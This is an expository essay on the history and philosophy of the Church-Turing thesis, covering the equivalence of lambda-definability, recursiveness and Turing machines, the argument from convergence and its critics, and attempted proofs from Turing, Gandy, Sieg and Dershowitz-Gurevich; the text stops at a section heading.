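Such a term must be able to produce another copy of itself. In the looser calculus, the simplest method is a variation on (λx.xx)(λx.xx), the term that reproduces itself forever. For any term G, let W be λx.G(xx). Then WW reduces in one step to G(WW), so G receives a copy of WW to use or discard. If G discards the copy when k passes the test and otherwise applies it to k + 1, WW carries out the search.

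The proofs of the 1930s leave many such details to the reader. Turing said he was not attempting a formal proof that his machine for lambda terms works. Computers have now checked proofs of part of the cycle. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* (2020) presents a translation from recursive functions to Minsky machines, which store numbers in registers instead of on a tape, and also connects recursive functions with a version of the lambda calculus.

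### Diagonalization and partial functions

When Church proposed that every effectively calculable function is lambda-definable, Kleene tried to refute him by diagonalization, that is, by listing the lambda-definable functions and calculating a function that differs from each. He quickly saw that this cannot be done effectively and, in his words, "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

Given any effective list of total functions, such as a list of the primitive recursive functions, diagonalization produces a total function that is not on the list. In the 1930s Péter studied a hierarchy of such classes, with the primitive recursive functions at the bottom, followed by those that allow recursion on two variables at once, then three, and so on. If the rule that gives the values of the listed functions is general recursive, the missing function is general recursive too, so the class of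 general recursive functions has no effective list of its own.

The normal form theorem provides an effective list of the partial recursive functions. Let φₑ be the function with program number e, and let d(x) ≃ φₓ(x) + 1. Then d is partial recursive. Like Turing's diagonal machine, it has no value at its own program number, so the diagonal argument produces no contradiction.

Filling the gaps in d does not restore the contradiction, because no general recursive function agrees with d wherever d has a value. Suppose some general recursive function g did. Then g has a program number m, and since g is total, φₘ(m) has a value. So d(m) = φₘ(m) + 1 = g(m) + 1, and g does not agree with d at m. The partial recursive function d therefore cannot be obtained by removing values from a total recursive function. In his 1936 paper, Church allowed a function with missing values only if some total recursive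 function agrees with it wherever it is defined, and d does not meet that condition. Kleene introduced partial recursive functions without this restriction in 1938. By his account, Church and Turing had deliberately avoided them.

Diagonalization can repeatedly enlarge the class of primitive recursive functions. The class of partial recursive functions is stable because it already includes all the resulting functions, as well as its own diagonal function. A procedure for computing a function outside this class would need at least one step that is not recursive. The equivalence proofs don't rule out that a person could follow such a procedure by rote.

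Church used a diagonal argument, together with the equivalence, to prove that no recursive function decides which terms have a normal form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* outlines the proof. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be an effective list of the terms that have a normal form, and suppose that there is a way to decide whether any given term has one. Then one can calculate a function E as follows:

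- If Aₙ applied to the numeral for n reduces to the numeral for some m, then E(n) = m + 1.
- If it reduces to no numeral, then E(n) = 1.

The equivalence implies that some lambda term defines E. In Church's stricter calculus, that term must itself have a normal form, so it is Aₖ for some k. When Aₖ is applied to the numeral for k, it must give either a number 1 greater than the one it gives, or a number where it gives none. Both cases are contradictory, so no procedure can decide which terms have a normal form.

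### What the equivalence preserves

The three definitions are extensionally equivalent, meaning they define the same functions. The proofs also show how to turn any program of one kind into a program of another kind that calculates the same function. The American logician Hartley Rogers proved in 1958 that such translations can match programs one to one.

A numbering lists all partial recursive functions of one input as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, usually with many repetitions. It is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

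- There is a universal program, which calculates φₑ(x) from e and x.
- For every other numbering with a universal program, there is a computable translation that turns each program number into an acceptable-numbering program number for the same function.

The usual numberings of Turing machines and lambda terms are acceptable. Rogers's theorem states that for any two acceptable numberings φ and ψ, there is a computable one-to-one correspondence h from the whole numbers to themselves such that, for every e, function number e in φ is the same as function number h(e) in ψ.

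The proof relies on padding, which means adding operations to a program that return their input unchanged. *Kleene Normal Form* (Tourlakis, 2006) shows that every partial recursive function has infinitely many program numbers, because its programs can always be padded this way. To build h, one takes the first unmatched program on one side, translates it, and pads the translation until its number is unused. Then one does the same from the other side, and keeps alternating so that no program is left out.

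Some numberings are not acceptable. Also in 1958, Richard Friedberg constructed a numbering that has a universal program and includes every partial recursive function exactly once. There is no computable translation from Turing machines into this numbering. If there were, one could determine whether any two machines calculate the same function by comparing their translations, and no procedure can do that.

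Rogers's matching preserves only the function, so it can pair a fast program with a slow one, or two programs that use different methods. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates the second point with two descriptions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Both repeatedly replace the larger number by its remainder after division by the smaller. For 48 and 18 this gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The first finds each remainder by repeated subtraction, and the second allows any method. Every program that implements the first also implements the second, but a program that finds remainders by long division implements only the second. Seiller concludes that one cannot define an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs, because a single program can implement several algorithms.

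### The role of coding

The three definitions apply to different objects, so any theorem that equates them depends on a way of representing numbers by terms and by marks on a tape. Seiller argues that, "from a purely formal point of view", the papers of the 1930s do not properly establish the equivalence. He does not doubt the result. His argument compares what three theorems prove exactly:

- Turing proved that if a function f is lambda-definable on Church numerals, some machine prints f(0) strokes, a 0, f(1) strokes, a 0, and so on.
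- Turing also proved that if some machine prints this sequence, f is general recursive.
- Kleene proved that every general recursive function is lambda-definable on shifted numerals, where the Church numeral for 1 represents 0, the numeral for 2 represents 1, and so on.

Seiller points out three gaps. The theorems cover only total functions, and only unary notation, in which n strokes represent n. The cycle also ends with different numerals from those it began with.

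All three gaps are easy to close. If the calculus has a numeral for 0 and a term F calculates f on shifted numerals, then λn.pred(F(succ n)) calculates f on ordinary ones, where succ adds 1 and pred subtracts 1. Church had already noticed that he counted from 1 where Kleene counted from 0, and called the difference "unessential". Turing's format can't represent partial functions, since a machine that could find no value for f(3) would never print f(4), but Kleene's 1938 definition covers them. For binary notation, a machine can convert the digits into strokes, carry out the unary calculation and convert the result back.

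Seiller's own restatement includes the coding. Lambda terms and Turing machines can each implement all the partial recursive functions, in unary or in binary. Conversely, one can number the tapes and terms so that each step is a partial recursive function. Specifying the coding makes the theorem more exact without changing the class of functions.

Some codings change what a machine can calculate. *On the relation between representations and computability* (Casanova and Santini, 2017) describes a tape with one binary number to the left of the starting square and another to the right, each with its lowest digit nearest that square and no mark to show where it ends. No machine can determine whether the two numbers are equal. Suppose one could, and it took s steps to answer "equal" when both numbers were n. In s steps it can examine at most s squares on each side. If one copy of n is replaced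 by a different number with the same last s digits, the machine reads the same symbols as before and wrongly answers "equal". In unary, a machine can solve the problem by comparing the strokes on each side until one row runs out.

Their other example makes the halting problem solvable. The tape contains the usual description of a machine and its input, plus an extra symbol that is 1 if that machine halts on that input and 0 if it doesn't. A machine then only has to read the extra symbol. Casanova and Santini argue that this coding can't be rejected as uncomputable, because computability applies only to things already written on a tape. They suggest requiring instead that a machine can list all the valid tapes. That excludes the rigged coding, because otherwise one could solve the halting problem by waiting for the right description to appear in the list and reading the symbol next to it.

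A machine can calculate the same functions in any two codings of the whole numbers if, in each coding, it can see where each code ends and can calculate the code for n + 1 from the code for n. It can then turn n strokes into the code for n by starting from the code for 0 and adding 1 n times. It can also turn the code back into strokes by counting up from 0 until it reaches a matching code, so it can translate between the two codings. More generally, Boker and Dershowitz (2022) report in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* that for other countable collections, such as strings or terms, any one-to-one mapping into the whole numbers that preserves the collection's structure leads to the same computable functions. The philosopher Michael Rescorla has objected that a definition of computability is circular if it relies on conditions like the two for whole numbers, which refer to what a machine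 can do.

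## What the agreement of the definitions proves

The equivalence proofs compare the formal definitions only with one another, so they do not show that the definitions match the informal notion of computability. The Church–Turing thesis is that every function calculable by an effective procedure is computable by a Turing machine. The converse is easy to show, because a clerk can follow a machine's table by rote. The definitions could therefore be wrong only by leaving out some calculable functions, as primitive recursion does. Many logicians treat the agreement of the definitions as strong evidence that they leave nothing out. This agreement did not convince Gödel, who seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's paper appeared.

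### From the first guess to general acceptance

In early 1932, Kleene looked for a predecessor function because he was trying to derive the standard axioms for whole numbers in Church's system of logic, and one of them says that two numbers with the same successor are equal. After he found the function, he and Church kept thinking of other functions that a person could calculate, and he kept finding lambda terms for them. Kleene recalled working out how to define functions by cases that spring, and the least-number search came to him while he was trying to think of harder examples. Church began to ask whether they already had all the effectively calculable functions. Their confidence rested on every example having worked, since they did not yet have a second definition to compare with the first.

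Church turned the guess into a definite proposal in February or March 1934, according to Sieg (1997), in *Step by Recursive Step*. He had begun to stress the importance of lambda-definability in its own right when the rest of his logic started to look inconsistent. Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He introduced general recursiveness in his Princeton lectures that spring, but Zach, in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, points out that he at first meant it only as an exact version of "recursive", not as a definition of "effectively calculable". In a 1965 letter, Gödel wrote that he had been "not at all convinced" at the time that his concept covered all possible recursions.

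Church and Kleene then proved that the two definitions are equivalent. When Church announced his thesis in April 1935, he stated it in terms of Gödel's notion instead of his own. One reason he gave in the abstract was that other plausible definitions had turned out to be either equivalent to general recursiveness or weaker. In a footnote to the full paper of 1936, he wrote that the agreement "adds to the strength" of the arguments in his main text. He was also cautious about how far anyone can justify matching a formal definition to an intuitive notion.

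Gödel was at Princeton when Church first made the proposal, and he had supplied one of the two definitions, but there is no sign that their equivalence changed his mind. Turing's paper, which argued from what a person does when calculating, did change it, and Gödel later called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Church also saw the advantage of Turing's definition, and wrote in a 1937 review that it makes the identification with effectiveness "evident immediately", without the preliminary theorems that the other two require. In the same year Turing published his full proof that all three define the same functions.

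### The argument from convergence

Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's doctoral student, later called this line of reasoning the "argument by confluence". One can set it out in four premises:

- The definitions differ widely.
- Their authors reached them separately.
- The definitions pick out the same functions.
- If they had missed the informal notion, they would probably have missed it in different ways and so disagreed.

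The definitions of computability agree, so they probably capture it correctly. Lecture notes from MIT compare this to clever people working separately on a problem and reaching the same answer. If their methods are very different, they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

In his 1952 textbook, Kleene drew a slightly different conclusion, that a class of functions to which so many notions lead must be "fundamental". This conclusion is easier to defend than the thesis, because a class can be fundamental to mathematics without being the class of functions that a clerk can calculate.

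The agreement of the definitions is a theorem, so any weakness in the argument must lie in its other premises. The definitions look different, but long lists of them exaggerate the variety. Post's worker and Turing's machine are nearly the same device. Kleene listed several variants of the lambda calculus that define the same functions, and gave their agreement less weight than the agreement between unrelated definitions.

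The definitions also all assume that a calculation is a series of steps that a primitive recursive test can check. By Kleene's normal form theorem, any definition of this kind yields only partial recursive functions, though it may not yield all of them. This makes the agreement less surprising. The thesis therefore depends on whether everything a clerk can do by rote breaks down into steps like these. Church assumed this in 1936, when he required each step of an algorithm to be effectively calculable and interpreted that to mean recursive. He wrote that without some such interpretation, it was hard to see how the notion of an algorithm could have any exact meaning.

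The authors also did not work entirely independently. Church, Kleene, Rosser and Gödel were all in Princeton in 1934. Church's group had studied Gödel's 1931 paper closely, and Zach reports that Kleene developed arithmetic in the lambda calculus partly to reproduce Gödel's incompleteness result there. Kleene also contributed to the version of Gödel's definition that Church used. Still, lambda-definability and Gödel's definition had separate origins. Herbrand's letter to Gödel dates from April 1931, before Kleene began exploring what lambda terms could define.

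Turing is the clearest case of independence. Church's review confirms that Turing's work was nearly complete, and known to several people, when Church's own paper appeared. Post's 1936 paper was independent only of Turing's, but Post had done much more in the early 1920s than he disclosed at the time. In an account from about 1941, he described a "complete normal system" that he said corresponded to Turing's universal machine. He had also argued that the decision problem for systems of this type has no solution. The account did not appear until 1965, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the account is accurate, Post had reached an equivalent notion about a decade before the others.

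That leaves perhaps three separate lines of work: the one at Princeton, Turing's, and Post's early one. All three began with questions about formal logic, so they may have rested on the same assumptions about what a procedure is.

Later definitions, such as Andrey Markov's string-rewriting algorithms of 1951 and the register machines of 1963, provide a different kind of evidence. By then everybody knew which class of functions to expect, so it was no longer surprising that the definitions agreed. But a calculable function outside the class would have refuted the thesis, and the MIT notes report that logicians made a fair amount of effort to find one and failed.

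### Could all the definitions share an error?

The logician Georg Kreisel objected in 1965 that the equivalence proofs do not support the thesis, because nothing "excludes the case of a systematic error". If the definitions all made the same mistake, they would still agree with one another.

The primitive recursive functions show that this can happen. They are exactly the functions that computer programs can calculate when the number of times each loop runs must be fixed before the loop begins. A logician and a programmer could therefore arrive at two very different definitions, prove them equivalent, and both leave out Péter's function π.

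The diagonal argument exposes this error, and the partial recursive functions avoid it. This is a good reply to the worry that the same mistake has been repeated, but it can't rule out a mistake of an unknown kind.

Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich called the argument from convergence "weak" in 2008. A proof that several definitions are equivalent shows only that all of them are right or all of them are wrong. They added that Newtonian mechanics lasted much longer than the thesis had by then before physicists found it inadequate. Their logical point is correct, but the argument's conclusion is only that a shared error is unlikely, not impossible. The comparison with physics is weaker, because Newtonian mechanics failed for objects much faster or smaller than anyone had measured before, and it is hard to think of a similar discovery about a clerk calculating with pencil and paper.

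Elliott Mendelson, an American logician who defended the thesis, put the same worry more mildly in 1990, writing that the equivalent definitions might all describe a concept "related to, but not identical with, effective computability". Since a clerk can calculate every Turing-computable function, that concept would have to be narrower than effective calculability. Nobody has described a rote procedure for calculating a function that the definitions leave out. The failure to find one is evidence for the thesis, but the agreement of the definitions adds nothing to that evidence.

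Gandy thought that such evidence could never settle the question, because some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". A counterexample could not just combine familiar methods, because the computable functions are closed under all the known ways of making new procedures from old ones, such as substitution and recursion. Gurevich noted in 2012 that Turing machines can also simulate parallel algorithms that work in step and sequential algorithms that interact with their surroundings. Once the new method was written down, people would also have to be able to follow it without insight, even if discovering it took genius.

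The Hungarian logician László Kalmár made a more specific attack in 1959. Suppose f is a computable function of two inputs, and the question is whether, for a given x, there is any y with f(x, y) = 0. For some choices of f, no Turing machine can answer this for every x. Kalmár proposed calculating f(x, 0), f(x, 1) and so on while looking for a proof, by any correct method, that no zero exists. If one of the two searches always succeeds, a person can answer the question for every x. The thesis therefore seems to imply that for some x there is no zero, but no correct argument of any kind will ever prove this. Kalmár found that implausible.

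Mendelson replied in 1963 that Kalmár's search is not an effective procedure. "Use any correct method of proof" is not an exact instruction, and a clerk would need ingenuity to follow it. A fixed list of axioms and rules would make the instruction exact, but a Turing machine could then carry out the search too, and the search must fail for some x. Kalmár's argument may show that mathematicians can make discoveries in ways that no machine can. The thesis is compatible with this, because it concerns only what people can do by rote.

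### Post's working hypothesis

Church had offered his thesis as a definition. Post accepted the evidence for it, but in 1936 he called it a "working hypothesis" and complained that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He planned to study wider and wider kinds of procedure and show that each reduces to his own simple one. He thought that if this succeeded, the hypothesis would become something like a law of nature.

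Church replied in his 1937 review of Post's paper that effectiveness in the ordinary sense has no exact definition, so a hypothesis about it has no exact meaning either. He argued that if we define effectiveness as computability by a machine of finite size, there is no hypothesis left to verify.

A definition can't be false, but it can fail to capture what people meant by a word. Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a procedure in the ordinary sense, so the proof that the *Entscheidungsproblem* is unsolvable under Church's definition answers their question only if the definition matches that sense. Church had given reasons in 1936 for thinking that it did. A claim that needs reasons could turn out to be wrong, so Post's description fits Church's paper better than Church's own does.

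### Computability does not depend on the formal system

Gödel found another kind of agreement, among formal systems of different strengths. A function f that a system can express is computable in that system if, for every m, the system proves f(m) = n for the correct n and no other. In a note added to a 1936 abstract, Gödel observed that every function computable in any stronger system is already computable in ordinary arithmetic, even though the stronger system proves more theorems.

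A clerk can list all the proofs of a formal system and, to find f(m), go through the list until a proof of f(m) = n appears for some n. This search is a recursive procedure however strong the axioms are. A stronger system can shorten proofs enormously, which was the main subject of Gödel's abstract, but it does not make any more functions computable.

In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, Gödel said that Turing's concept owed its great importance largely to this feature. He called the concept absolute, meaning that it does not depend on the choice of formalism, and he contrasted it with provability and definability:

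- **Provability:** Any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement undecided. One can add that statement as an axiom, but the stronger system then leaves another statement undecided. No formal system captures everything that is provable in some system.
- **Definability:** If one numbers the statements of arithmetic, no formula in the language of arithmetic defines the set of numbers that belong to true statements. A richer language can define that set, but cannot define its own truths in the same way.

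In both cases, a diagonal argument leads from each system or language to a stronger one. For computability, the argument does not lead to a broader notion of computability, and Gödel called this a kind of miracle.

This result extends the agreement from a handful of definitions to infinitely many formal systems, though it relies on the same assumption as those definitions. Taking all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms would make many more functions computable in the resulting system. However, no clerk could use that system, because no procedure can tell which statements are axioms. Gödel's result therefore shows that strengthening the axioms never makes more functions computable as long as a procedure can check the proofs. It leaves open whether every effective procedure amounts to a search through such proofs.

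### What mathematicians use the agreement for

Mathematicians often appeal to the agreement for purposes other than establishing the thesis. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes three practical uses.

One of them, which Chen calls the Conjecture Heuristic, is that after several definitions have turned out equivalent, it is reasonable to guess that the next will be too. Church's offer to Gödel and Post's expectation about his worker both rested on such a guess. Chen concedes that this is ordinary induction. It does not require the thesis, since one can expect two definitions to agree while doubting that either is correct. For example, Stephen Wolfram did not have to decide what effective calculability is before conjecturing that a certain class of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple local rules, can carry out universal computation.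 One of these automata, Rule 110, turned out to be universal.

Another use, Rigor Assurance, lets authors describe a procedure in ordinary language and assume that a Turing machine can carry it out. Textbooks call this "proof by Church's thesis". The name is misleading, because an author who argues this way must be ready to write out the formal program if a reader objects. The author needs experience in translating informal descriptions and the knowledge that any of the equivalent formalisms will do. Chen supports this with studies of computation that runs for infinitely many steps. Authors in that field also replace formal details with informal descriptions and say that they are applying a kind of Church–Turing thesis. But they can't be relying on the truth of such a thesis, because there is no everyday notion of an infinite calculation for their definitions to capture.

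Coding Invariance means that a theorem does not depend on how the objects are represented. Proofs in computability theory often begin with a numbering of all programs, without specifying which one. With a different numbering, the proof may produce a different set of numbers, but that set still has the property stated in the theorem. Coding Invariance rests on proved equivalences between codings, so it doesn't need the thesis either.

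Researchers notice the value of this invariance when it fails. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined a quantum version of the Turing machine and placed no restriction on the numbers, called amplitudes, that govern its transitions. Leonard Adleman and colleagues then showed that such machines could decide uncountably many sets, including ones that no Turing machine can decide. The extra power came from the amplitudes, whose digits can encode the answers to an unsolvable problem, such as whether each Turing machine halts. Bernstein and Vazirani's 1997 version allows only efficiently computable amplitudes. With this restriction, quantum machines compute the same functions as ordinary ones.

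Chen uses the distinction to settle a dispute about proofs "by Church's thesis". Some logicians regard them as a routine way to save space. Luca San Mauro replied in 2018 that this view overlooks a special feature of computability, that its constructions do not depend on any particular formalism. On Chen's account both sides are right, because the logicians describe Rigor Assurance and San Mauro describes Coding Invariance.

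Church and Turing's 1936 conclusion that no effective procedure solves the *Entscheidungsproblem* depends on the thesis being true. Anyone who claims that a function is computable can be asked for a program that computes it, but no program could justify the step from "no machine solves this problem" to "no effective procedure solves it". That step relies on the thesis alone. Chen leaves this use of the thesis to a planned second part, which does not seem to have appeared yet. That part is meant to separate evidence that a formal concept is correct from evidence that it is fruitful or that its definition is robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the thesis needs a direct argument from first principles, and finds one in Turing's analysis of a person calculating.

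## Turing's analysis and the attempts to prove the thesis

Turing gave a direct argument for the Church–Turing thesis in *On Computable Numbers*. He asked which processes a person can carry out in calculating a number, and argued that a machine can carry out all of them. Most later attempts to prove the thesis build on this argument, though logicians still disagree about whether any of them succeeds.

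### The limits on a human calculator

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person who calculated, often for a living. Turing's computer, here called the clerk, writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing replaced the sheet with a strip one square high, on the ground that calculation does not need the second dimension. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and on the clerk's "state of mind", which leaves no room for guesses or coin tosses. Turing then set four limits:

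| Limit | Turing's reason | What a clerk could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many symbols | Some of infinitely many symbols would be too alike to tell apart | Give each number its own symbol, and each symbol its own ready-made answer |
| A bounded number of squares in view | Nobody can tell 999999999999999 from 9999999999999999 at a glance | Take in a row of any length at once and give its ready-made answer |
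| Finitely many states of mind | Some of infinitely many states would be so close that the clerk would confuse them | Enter a new state at each stroke of the input, and let the last state fix the answer |
| Bounded moves | The clerk must recognize the new squares immediately | Go in one step to the first square whose number belongs to a machine that never halts |

The first three limits keep the clerk's instructions finite. There are only finitely many combinations of a state of mind and visible symbols, so a finite table can list what the clerk does in each case. If any of the three limits failed, the table could have infinitely many entries, and one could "calculate" any function by building its values into the table.

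The limit on moves ensures that no single step can include a long or impossible search. Turing's example is a mathematical paper so long that it reaches Theorem 157767733443477. A reader who meets a later reference to that theorem can't find it at a glance and has to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

Turing supported the limit on symbols with a geometrical argument. He treated a symbol as a patch of ink in a small square, and measured the difference between two symbols by the work of moving ink to turn one into the other. With infinitely many symbols, some pairs would differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Turing also argued that the limits restrict the clerk very little. A clerk who needs more symbols can use strings of them, as we do when we write 17. The clerk can also look several times to see more squares, and write more on the paper instead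 of using more complicated states of mind.

Finally, Turing divided the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. Each one changes a single visible symbol or shifts the clerk's view, and may also change the clerk's state of mind.

### From the clerk to the machine

Let B be the greatest number of squares the clerk can see at once, and L the greatest distance the clerk's view can shift in one step. Turing described a machine that scans B squares, moves up to L squares at a time and has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind. It can copy the clerk's work step by step.

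An ordinary Turing machine reads one square and moves one square at a time, but it can do the clerk's work more slowly. It visits the B squares in turn and records their symbols in its state. With ten symbols, five adjacent squares can hold 100,000 combinations, so the machine needs far more states than the clerk, though still finitely many. If the squares are not adjacent, it can mark them with special symbols and move between them. It replaces a jump of L squares with L single moves.

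It is therefore a theorem that a clerk who works within the limits can calculate only Turing-computable functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that to prove the thesis, one would also have to prove that the limits hold for all calculation by rote, and nobody has. Turing admitted that all arguments on this question are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", but Gandy thought Turing's argument as rigorous as many proofs that mathematicians accept.

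### Objections to single premises

In 1988 Gandy complained that Turing had dealt with two-dimensional paper "much too briefly". If one copies a sheet onto a strip row by row, two squares that touched vertically end up a whole row apart. A short move on the sheet can then become a move of any length on the strip, which breaks the fourth limit.

A Turing machine can reproduce a clerk's work on squared paper by keeping a list of the squares the clerk has written on, each with its row number, column number and symbol. To move up one square, it searches the list for the square in the same column and the row above. This takes many steps instead of one, but it gives the same result. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, raise a broader doubt about whether strings of symbols can encode every elaborate data structure that someone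 might use in a calculation.

The phrase "state of mind" also troubled readers, and Turing offered a way to avoid it. A clerk can stop at any point, forget everything and resume later by following a written note. Suppose the clerk stops after every step. For state q₂ of the addition machine described earlier, the note would read: "If the square is blank, write a stroke, move right and write out the note for q₃. If it holds a stroke, move right and write out this note again." The current note and the symbols on the tape then determine the rest of the calculation, regardless of the clerk's state of mind.

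Gödel accepted Turing's analysis in the 1930s but criticized it in a note from around 1972. He objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of distinguishable states might grow toward infinity while someone applies a procedure. Kleene replied that one mathematician can describe an algorithm completely to another before anyone uses it. Nobody could explain, in a finite conversation, a procedure that depends on states of mind that develop only afterward.

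According to *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Gödel wrongly assumed that Turing was trying to show that mental procedures in general cannot go beyond mechanical ones. The 1936 paper leaves room for the growth Gödel had in mind. Turing discussed an uncomputable sequence of digits that records which machines print digits forever. As far as anyone knew, he wrote, people might be able to find any given number of its digits, but they would eventually need "an essentially new method" to find more. The thesis covers only work done by rote, so it does not cover the invention of new methods.

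### Linking symbols to numbers

Turing's clerk handles marks on paper, but the usual statement of the thesis concerns functions on numbers. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) accepts the thesis but argues that Turing's limits on the clerk do not define what it is to calculate such a function, because they restrict what the clerk does with the marks but not which numbers the marks represent.

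Rescorla shows how much this matters with a rigged notation. Let X be the set of numbers of Turing machines that halt on an empty tape. Suppose, for illustration, that its members begin 2, 3, 7 and that the remaining numbers begin 0, 1, 4. Rows with an even number of strokes represent the members of X in order, and rows with an odd number represent the rest:

| Strokes in the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
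|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number it represents | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The clerk can tell whether the number on the paper belongs to X just by checking whether the row has an even number of strokes. The clerk stays within all of Turing's limits and still solves a version of the halting problem.

The natural response is to require that a clerk can work out by rote which number each row represents. Rescorla uses this requirement to repair the argument for the thesis. But a definition of calculation that includes it is circular, because it explains calculation in terms of calculating what a symbol represents. Fixing a single notation, such as strokes, avoids the circularity, but the definition then covers only calculation in that notation, and people have also calculated in Roman numerals and in the Babylonian base 60.

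Other repairs set conditions only on marks. One is to require that a clerk can translate the notation into strokes by rote. Rescorla answers that this selects the right notations only because strokes were suitable to begin with, and that requiring translation into the rigged notation would select the wrong ones. The American philosopher Stewart Shapiro proposed instead that a clerk must be able to write the numeral for n + 1 when given the numeral for n. Rescorla considers this better, but constructs a notation with several numerals for the same number, in which a clerk can always add 1 but has no general method for telling which number a numeral represents.

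Boker and Dershowitz require that every function a Turing machine can ordinarily compute stays computable in the new notation. The rigged notation fails this test because no machine can add 1 in it. If a machine could, it could start from the row for 0, count up to any number and check whether the resulting row was even. This would solve the halting problem in ordinary notation too.

Rescorla's objection therefore applies to the claim that Turing explained the meaning of "calculable function on numbers", not to the thesis itself. It also does not affect the 1936 result on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, which concerns formulas. Formulas are strings of symbols, and Rescorla grants that Turing may have correctly analyzed calculation with strings.

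### Squeezing arguments

In one famous case, an informal notion seems provably to match a formal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the method, now called a squeezing argument, to a 1967 paper by Kreisel about logical validity. Informally, as in the *Entscheidungsproblem*, a formula is valid if it is true however one interprets it. The usual formal definition requires it to be true in every structure, where a structure is a set of objects with a meaning for each predicate. The two definitions could disagree about which formulas are valid. There is no set of all sets, so a formula might be true in every structure and still be false when it is about all sets together.

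Kreisel's argument has three steps:

- Every formula with a formal proof is informally valid, because the axioms are plainly valid and the rules never lead from valid formulas to an invalid one.
- Every informally valid formula is true in every structure, because a structure in which it was false would be a counterexample.
- Every formula that is true in every structure has a formal proof. This is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929.

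Every provable formula is valid, every valid formula is true in every structure, and every formula true in every structure is provable, so the three classes are the same. Validity is the informal notion here, and it lies between two formal ones. Only the third step is pure mathematics. Chow (2016) stresses in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* that one still has to affirm a relationship between the informal concept and the two formal bounds, and that this part of the argument "is not mathematical".

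The Turing-computable functions provide a lower bound for the calculable functions, since a clerk can follow any machine's table. A matching upper bound is harder to establish. The class of all functions on whole numbers includes every calculable function, but it also includes uncomputable ones, so it is larger than the lower bound. The functions that a clerk can calculate within Turing's limits do match the lower bound, but the objectors dispute that they include every calculable function.

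In Kreisel's case, a counterexample in the formal sense is automatically one in the informal sense. Calculability has no such guarantee, because the upper bound has to cover procedures nobody has thought of. The squeeze is still useful, since it is easier to judge whether a clerk uses finitely many symbols than whether every calculable function is recursive. *Human-Effective Computability* reports that Kreisel considered Turing's analysis a particularly successful exercise in "informal rigour", his term for reasoning exactly about informal notions.

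### Three sets of axioms

Later authors tried to widen the upper bound or to state it more exactly. Gandy's axioms of 1980 concern machines instead of clerks. They are derived from two physical assumptions, a minimum size for atoms and a maximum speed for signals. In Boker and Dershowitz's summary there are four principles:

- One can describe each state of the device by a finite set whose members are also finite sets, and so on down.
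- There is a limit on how deeply these sets are nested.
- A finite stock of basic parts is enough to assemble every state.
- The next state of each region depends only on a neighborhood of bounded size.

In Gandy's machines, any number of regions may change at once, as in a grid of cells that all update together. A clerk could not do this in one step, but Gandy proved that such machines still compute only Turing-computable functions. This theorem goes further than the thesis needs. Whether every discrete machine obeys the four principles remains an informal question, now one about physics. Critics have suggested that quantum systems and devices whose parts do not update in step may not. Gandy noted that even Newtonian mechanics would allow exceptions, since it permits rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed.

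Wilfried Sieg reduced Turing's limits on the clerk to two. A clerk can immediately recognize only a bounded number of configurations, and can change only those. In Sieg's formal version there is a finite list of patterns. Each state contains exactly one largest pattern from the list, a fixed operation replaces it, and everything else stays the same. A Turing machine can therefore compute whatever such a system computes. One still has to use the informal notion to claim that all work by rote has this form. Sieg also relies on it when he requires a "suitable" encoding of numbers without defining "suitable", which leaves Rescorla's problem open.

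Gandy and Sieg both represent states as sets. Dershowitz and Gurevich object that someone who calculates with graphs or matrices must first encode them, and that only intuition then supports the claim that the encoding is effective. Their own postulates allow almost any kind of data:

- A calculation is a sequence of separate states, each of which determines the next, if there is one.
- A state is a collection of objects with named operations on them. Only the way the operations relate the objects matters, not what the objects are.
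- The values of a fixed, finite list of expressions determine every change of state.
- At the start, only "undeniably computable" operations are available.

In Euclid's algorithm, for example, a state contains two numbers, a and b, and the remainder operation. A few expressions, such as b and the remainder of a divided by b, determine every change of state, however large the numbers are. By contrast, checking whether any of the values f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1) equals f(n) cannot be a single step, because the number of values to inspect grows with n.

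Gurevich had already proved that a simple kind of program, an abstract state machine, can imitate step by step any procedure that satisfies the first three postulates. But those three also allow procedures that work with exact lengths, or whose basic operations include solving any Diophantine equation. The fourth postulate excludes these. If the initial operations are those of school arithmetic, the remaining procedures calculate only partial recursive functions.

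The choice of postulates, especially the fourth, still depends on the informal notion. Dershowitz and Gurevich also give a broader version that allows other objects, provided that some encoding turns the basic operations on them into recursive functions. Boker and Dershowitz concede that this is somewhat circular. Their own 2005 version instead requires the initial state to contain only finite data, apart from a domain of objects that each have exactly one name built from basic symbols. They proved that the two versions yield the same notion of effectiveness. They also acknowledge the natural criticism that proving the thesis from postulates "moves the goalpost", because one can now ask whether the postulates cover everything effective.

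Dershowitz and Gurevich assume much less about the data than Sieg does. They assume more than Gandy about the order of work, since they exclude machines whose parts act independently. That exclusion hardly matters for a thesis about one person calculating by hand.

### Calculation as deduction

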